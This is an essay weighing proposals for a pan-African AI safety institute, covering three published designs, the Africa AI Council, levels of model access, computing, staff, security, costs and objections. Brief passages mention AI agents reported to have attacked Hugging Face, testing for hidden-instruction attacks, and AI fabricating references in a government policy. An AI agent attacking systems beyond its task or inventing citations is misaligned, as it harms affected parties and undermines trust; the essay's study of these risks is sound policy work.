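Kenya is the only African state that tests models alongside other governments' safety institutes, and it has only a handful of people doing so. Since 2025, researchers have published three proposals for a body that would do this work for the whole continent. All three would pool experts from African countries. None includes a budget or a plan for getting access to a model that its developer did not want to share.

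### Three designs

The proposal by Segun and colleagues, from August 2025, is the broadest. Their action plan has five parts:

1. a human rights approach to AI safety, with stronger laws and a say for the communities that AI affects
2. an African AI safety institute
3. public education about AI, through free online courses and school curricula
4. an early-warning system for AI-driven threats, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages
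5. an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security

The institute would test AI models built in Africa, study large-scale risks on the continent and advise governments. It would also send local teams to deal with particular problems, such as disinformation. The proposal includes only one sentence on frontier models, which recommends that the institute seek enough computing power to evaluate them. As described, the institute would mostly examine systems far weaker than those that pose the worst risks.

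The forum is the most detailed part of the plan. The African Union Commission would run it for at least ten years. The forum's most valuable job would probably be bargaining with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states. It would also publish a yearly report on AI risks and incidents and draft model regulations.

The early-warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio, but not for epidemics or cyberattacks. False alarms could far outnumber real ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country produces a million posts a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and that the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would raise 900 correct alarms and about 20,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real. Accuracy would also vary by language. According to Capital FM's *Africa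 is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?*, a 2025 study found that large AI models consistently supported only four African languages: Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy. Segun and colleagues want the system to cover Oromo, which is not one of them.

Governments could also abuse such a system. Segun and colleagues want the authorities to act on its alarms quickly, but they warn that many African leaders do not tolerate opposition, and cite a report that Nigeria's government sought the power to delete posts on Twitter. It would be safer to send the alarms to journalists or an independent body than to a ministry of information.

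Joanna Wiaterek, Cecil Abungu and Chinasa Okolo made a narrower proposal for Brookings in May 2025. They wanted the Africa AI Council, a new advisory body, to convene a temporary working group of available African experts. The group would agree on a regional position on AI risks and represent the Council abroad, including at the network of AI safety institutes. A permanent task force would then check that models deployed in Africa met safety standards and help countries set up their own units. As those units matured, the task force would become a forum for sharing what they had learned.

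They left open who would host the task force and suggested building on existing groups such as the ILINA Program, Action Lab Africa and the Wits MIND Institute. Abungu coordinates ILINA, so he has an interest in that choice, but there are so few groups that almost any expert would have a similar interest.

In July 2026, Orembo proposed a regional institute that would work through the African Union. She thinks it is unrealistic for every African country to build its own evaluation body. Because she is concerned with deployment risks, the institute would examine imported AI systems in the languages and institutions in which people use them. Civil-society groups would help, because they often hear about harm before it is officially reported.

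| | Segun and colleagues | Brookings | Orembo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | not named; the African Union Commission would run the forum | Africa AI Council for the working group; undecided for the task force | African Union |
| What it would test | African models, and frontier models if it had the computing power | models deployed in Africa | imported systems in African conditions |
| Who would pay | no funder named; the plan looks to companies and non-profits | no funder named | no funder named |
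| Authority | none stated for the institute; the forum would draft rules and negotiate | advice; no stated power to enforce standards | none stated |

The agreement between the proposals is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wiaterek and Abungu also co-wrote the 25-author white paper by Segun and colleagues. Orembo's proposal is the best guide to what an African institute should test, since institutes elsewhere are unlikely to test how a model works in a Ugandan clinic. The forum proposed in the white paper is the best idea for getting companies to cooperate, and it would fit with Orembo's proposal.

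### The Africa AI Council

Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African governments based in Kigali, announced the Africa AI Council in February 2025. Capital Business' *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness* (2025) described the Council's aim as making Africa a key player in the global AI economy. The Council is advisory and cannot make rules.

Smart Africa's board formally established the Council in November 2025, after more than 400 people applied to join. The press release *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (allAfrica, 2025) lists its 15 members. Seven are ministers, including those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The other eight include Vukosi Marivate, who also sits on the UN scientific panel, and staff of Google, Microsoft and the Gates Foundation.

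The Council has six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance, but none on safety. The governance group comes closest, covering regulation, standards, policy and ethics, according to *Smart Africa Launches Africa AI Council to Drive Continental AI Strategy*. The Council first met in person in Barcelona, alongside a telecoms trade fair. Wolfenden (2026), in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting*, reported progress on common policies, training and partnerships to speed up the adoption of AI, but did not mention severe risk.

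The Council's spending plans have the same emphasis. *Afrique : un fonds de 2,5 milliards de dollars envisagé*, published by THD, a Tunisian outlet whose chief executive sits on the Council, describes a proposed $2.5 billion AI fund. It lists $500 million to invest in other AI funds, $200 million each for co-investment and innovation contests, and $100 million for technical assistance, but nothing for testing models. These amounts add up to only $1 billion.

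Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo chose a regional body partly for speed, since plans for national AI governance often take one to two years or more. Nineteen months after they wrote, the Council had no safety working group. It may have an easy way to start one through the AI Leaders Collective, which Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched on 1 December 2026. The Collective will bring in outside experts for short projects, each on a single question from one of the six groups. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) gives no dates for the first projects. Without creating a new body, the governance group could use a project to ask what a government should check before it buys a frontier model for its hospitals.

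### The African Union's experts and the promised conference

In its 2024 Continental AI Strategy, the African Union promised an expert group on AI, peace and security, and an annual conference on AI safety and security. Segun and colleagues reported in August 2025 that the Union had appointed the group, which advises on AI and its effects on peace, security and governance. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who chairs the Union's Commission, had referred to the plan in a statement that March.

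The Peace and Security Council, the Union's standing body on conflicts, has also taken up the subject, asking the Commission in June 2024 to work towards a common African position on AI. These bodies could influence talks on autonomous weapons, where the Union already has a position. But they do not test models, and an adviser on armed conflict may not be the right person to judge whether a chatbot gives useful help with a pathogen.

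There is no public record that the Union had held the promised conference by December 2026. The closest event was a meeting in Addis Ababa in May 2025, which drew participants from more than 40 African countries, including heads of state. The African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025) called it a "High-Level Policy Dialogue on the Development and Regulation of AI". The meeting's main themes were investment, inclusion and innovation.

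Other organisations may fill the gap. Science Africa reports that a new AI institute at ACTS, a Kenyan technology policy centre, plans to convene an annual AI safety conference and expert groups on risk, though governments would have no obligation to attend a conference run by a think tank. The first phase of the African Union's strategy ends in 2026 and a review is due in 2027, so the Commission will soon have to explain what happened to its own conference.

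### Access to the model

An institute needs four things to test a frontier model, and access comes first. There are roughly three levels of it:

- **Ordinary customer access** lets testers put questions to the model that the public uses. This is enough to find out whether it misreads a Hausa medical note or follows a hidden instruction in a file.
- **Access with safeguards removed** shows what the model could do for someone who had got round its refusals. Testers need this to measure its ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.
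- **Access before release** lets them find a problem while the developer can still fix it or delay the launch.

Any African university can buy the first kind, but developers may suspend accounts that send many dangerous requests, so it would be wise to ask their permission first. The other two require the developer's agreement, even for the British institute.

Access to the strongest AI models became a more pressing problem in 2026, when developers restricted some of them because of cyber risk. No African government, regulator or research group has publicly reported being offered access to a restricted model, though such offers may be confidential. A country without access can't use these models to look for flaws in its own banks and power grid, and attackers may eventually have similar tools. Many African countries have computer incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks and already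 have a use for a restricted model. These teams could reasonably ask for access now, without waiting for an institute.

African governments have some leverage over AI developers as buyers. If twenty health ministries refused to deploy a model until an African institute had tested it, its developer would have a reason to cooperate. Donors have leverage too. The Gates Foundation is working with OpenAI to put AI tools in 1,000 clinics, and the foundation's Africa director, Paulin Basinga, sits on the Africa AI Council. He could ask for independent tests as a condition of the programme, which would probably achieve more than another declaration.

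### Computing, staff and security

Segun and colleagues say that scarce computing power makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated evaluations, and report that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The shortage matters for research on a model's inner workings and for running large models that anyone can download, but much less for testing closed models, which run on the developer's machines. If an institute gave an AI agent 200 tasks, ten times each, and each attempt used two million tokens at $10 per million, the test would cost $40,000, which is a lot for a volunteer group but not for a government.

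Staff are harder to find. A full programme needs engineers, security specialists, biologists, and people who know what effect a model's answer would have in a local hospital or police station. Africa has plenty of people with this local knowledge and many doctors with experience of Ebola or cholera outbreaks, but very few people who build evaluations professionally.

Language tests need staff with less specialised skills. A benchmark of 2,000 prompts in each of 25 languages, about the size of *AfriGuard*'s sets, would produce 50,000 answers per model. If three native speakers each spent two minutes on every answer, the marking would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working full time for a year. Ireri and colleagues' cheaper methods would reduce the hours, but automatic judges are still too unreliable in many African languages to replace the reviewers.

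Security is the biggest gap in the three proposals. A test that finds dangerous capabilities produces a record of how to cause harm, so an institute would need vetted staff, locked-down computers, and rules on which results to publish. A developer will not give a model without safeguards to anyone who can't meet these conditions. The need for security counts somewhat against hosting the institute at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa. Segun and colleagues cite 2020 reports that suspected Chinese hackers had taken footage from the headquarters' security cameras, which China denied.

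Tests of agents can also go wrong for people outside the laboratory. *Africa’s AI Push Needs Authority Limits for Autonomous Agents*, an opinion piece, draws on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Its main point is that risk depends on what an agent is allowed to do, so a weaker model with wide permissions may be more dangerous than a stronger one in a sealed environment. It proposes an "authority map" for every agent, which would record:

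- the information it can read
- the systems it can change
- the people it can contact
- the payments it can start
- how long it can run without human review

A new institute could begin by mapping the AI agents in government offices, which a ministry can do in its own offices without the developer's help and without running dangerous experiments.

### What it would cost

In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, or roughly US$7 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute reported an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The known grants for frontier safety work in Africa total $675,000, which would pay for about three days of the British institute's work.

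A small African institute that tested models in local languages and conditions need not cost anything like that. The following annual budget is a guess, but it gives the scale:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Core staff | 10 people at $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Native-speaker reviewers | 4 models, 5,000 hours each, at $15 an hour | $300,000 |
| Agent tests | 4 models at $40,000 | $160,000 |
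| Total | | $1,060,000 |

Offices, travel and security would cost extra. This is about a seventh of Canada's spending. It would not pay for serious work on biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, which needs more specialists and much tighter security. For those risks, an African institute would do better to send a few people to work at an existing institute.

### Objections

**There are too many AI bodies already.** *Another Commission for Global AI Governance* (Munga, 2026) reports that four overlapping global bodies met in Geneva in the same month. As a warning, Munga cites the Broadband Commission, a UN-backed body that made more than seventy recommendations over fifteen years, while only 36% of Africans use the internet. More AI bodies keep appearing in Africa. The Standard's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* describes the Africa Public Interest AI Council, which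 will advise governments on what AI means for ordinary people.

The objection holds for advisory bodies, but I don't think it applies to testing, which almost nobody does for Africa as a whole. An African institute would duplicate the British one if it spent its money repeating English-language weapons tests, and it would add little to the Cape Town hub if it mainly published reports on disinformation. It would need to commit to publishing test results each year, and to closing on a set date if it had not done so.

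Donors would control an African AI safety institute, since foreign money pays for most of the existing work in this area. The consultancy Qhala raised start-up funds from the Gates Foundation to help write the Africa AI Council's strategic plan, according to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*. British and Canadian aid pays for the Cape Town hub, and the Open Society Foundations support the new public interest council. If the institute were under the Africa AI Council, employees of Google and Microsoft would also sit on the body overseeing tests of their companies' models. They hold two of the Council's fifteen seats and can't control it, but they should have no say over tests or publication.

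African governments could afford the small version themselves, since $1.06 million divided among Smart Africa's 40 or so members is about $27,000 each a year. If they won't pay that, the most likely reason is that they don't want an institute very much. Most regional money for AI goes to other purposes. *East Africa Moves to Coordinate AI Strategy With Regional Fund* describes a planned East African fund to bring local AI products to market, and a $10 billion initiative by the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme to speed up AI adoption. "Trust" is one of the initiative's five pillars, so an institute might qualify for some of its money.

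An African AI safety institute would take scarce people from other work. Hiring ten evaluators could leave ILINA and AI Safety South Africa without staff, and ministries need the same people. Orembo points out that a pooled institute would at least spread their work across many countries. It could also offer permanent jobs to fellows who now leave for London or California. Secondments would help too. A Ghanaian health official, for example, could spend six months at the institute and take its methods home. But an institute that opened with a hundred posts would either leave most of them vacant or fill them with people who could not do the work.

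The strongest objection to the proposed institutes is that regulators would use the money better, because they have legal powers that none of the institutes would have. The Stimson Center recommends national oversight bodies for AI. A report by the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi and France's development agency found that 39 African countries now have working data protection authorities, up from fewer than ten in 2015. The report also argues for a $200 million fund to build up AI governance over five years (*Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance*, 2026). Kenya's proposed AI bill would create a commissioner, whose credibility depends on proper funding from the first day, according to the report. Zimbabwe's strategy names several new bodies, but none is operating yet.

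South Africa's government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after discovering that AI had fabricated some of its academic and legal references. A department in that position needs careful staff more than it needs a laboratory for frontier models.

I would give regulators the larger share of any new money and set up the institute as their testing service, with a seat for them on its board. A country that had to choose between a working data protection authority and a safety institute should choose the authority. But $1.06 million divided among 39 authorities is $27,000 each, which is less than half of one salary in the budget above and too little to test a frontier model. Kenya's Communications Authority already runs a sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies try out new AI applications. It could send difficult cases to a shared laboratory and use its own powers to act on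 the results.
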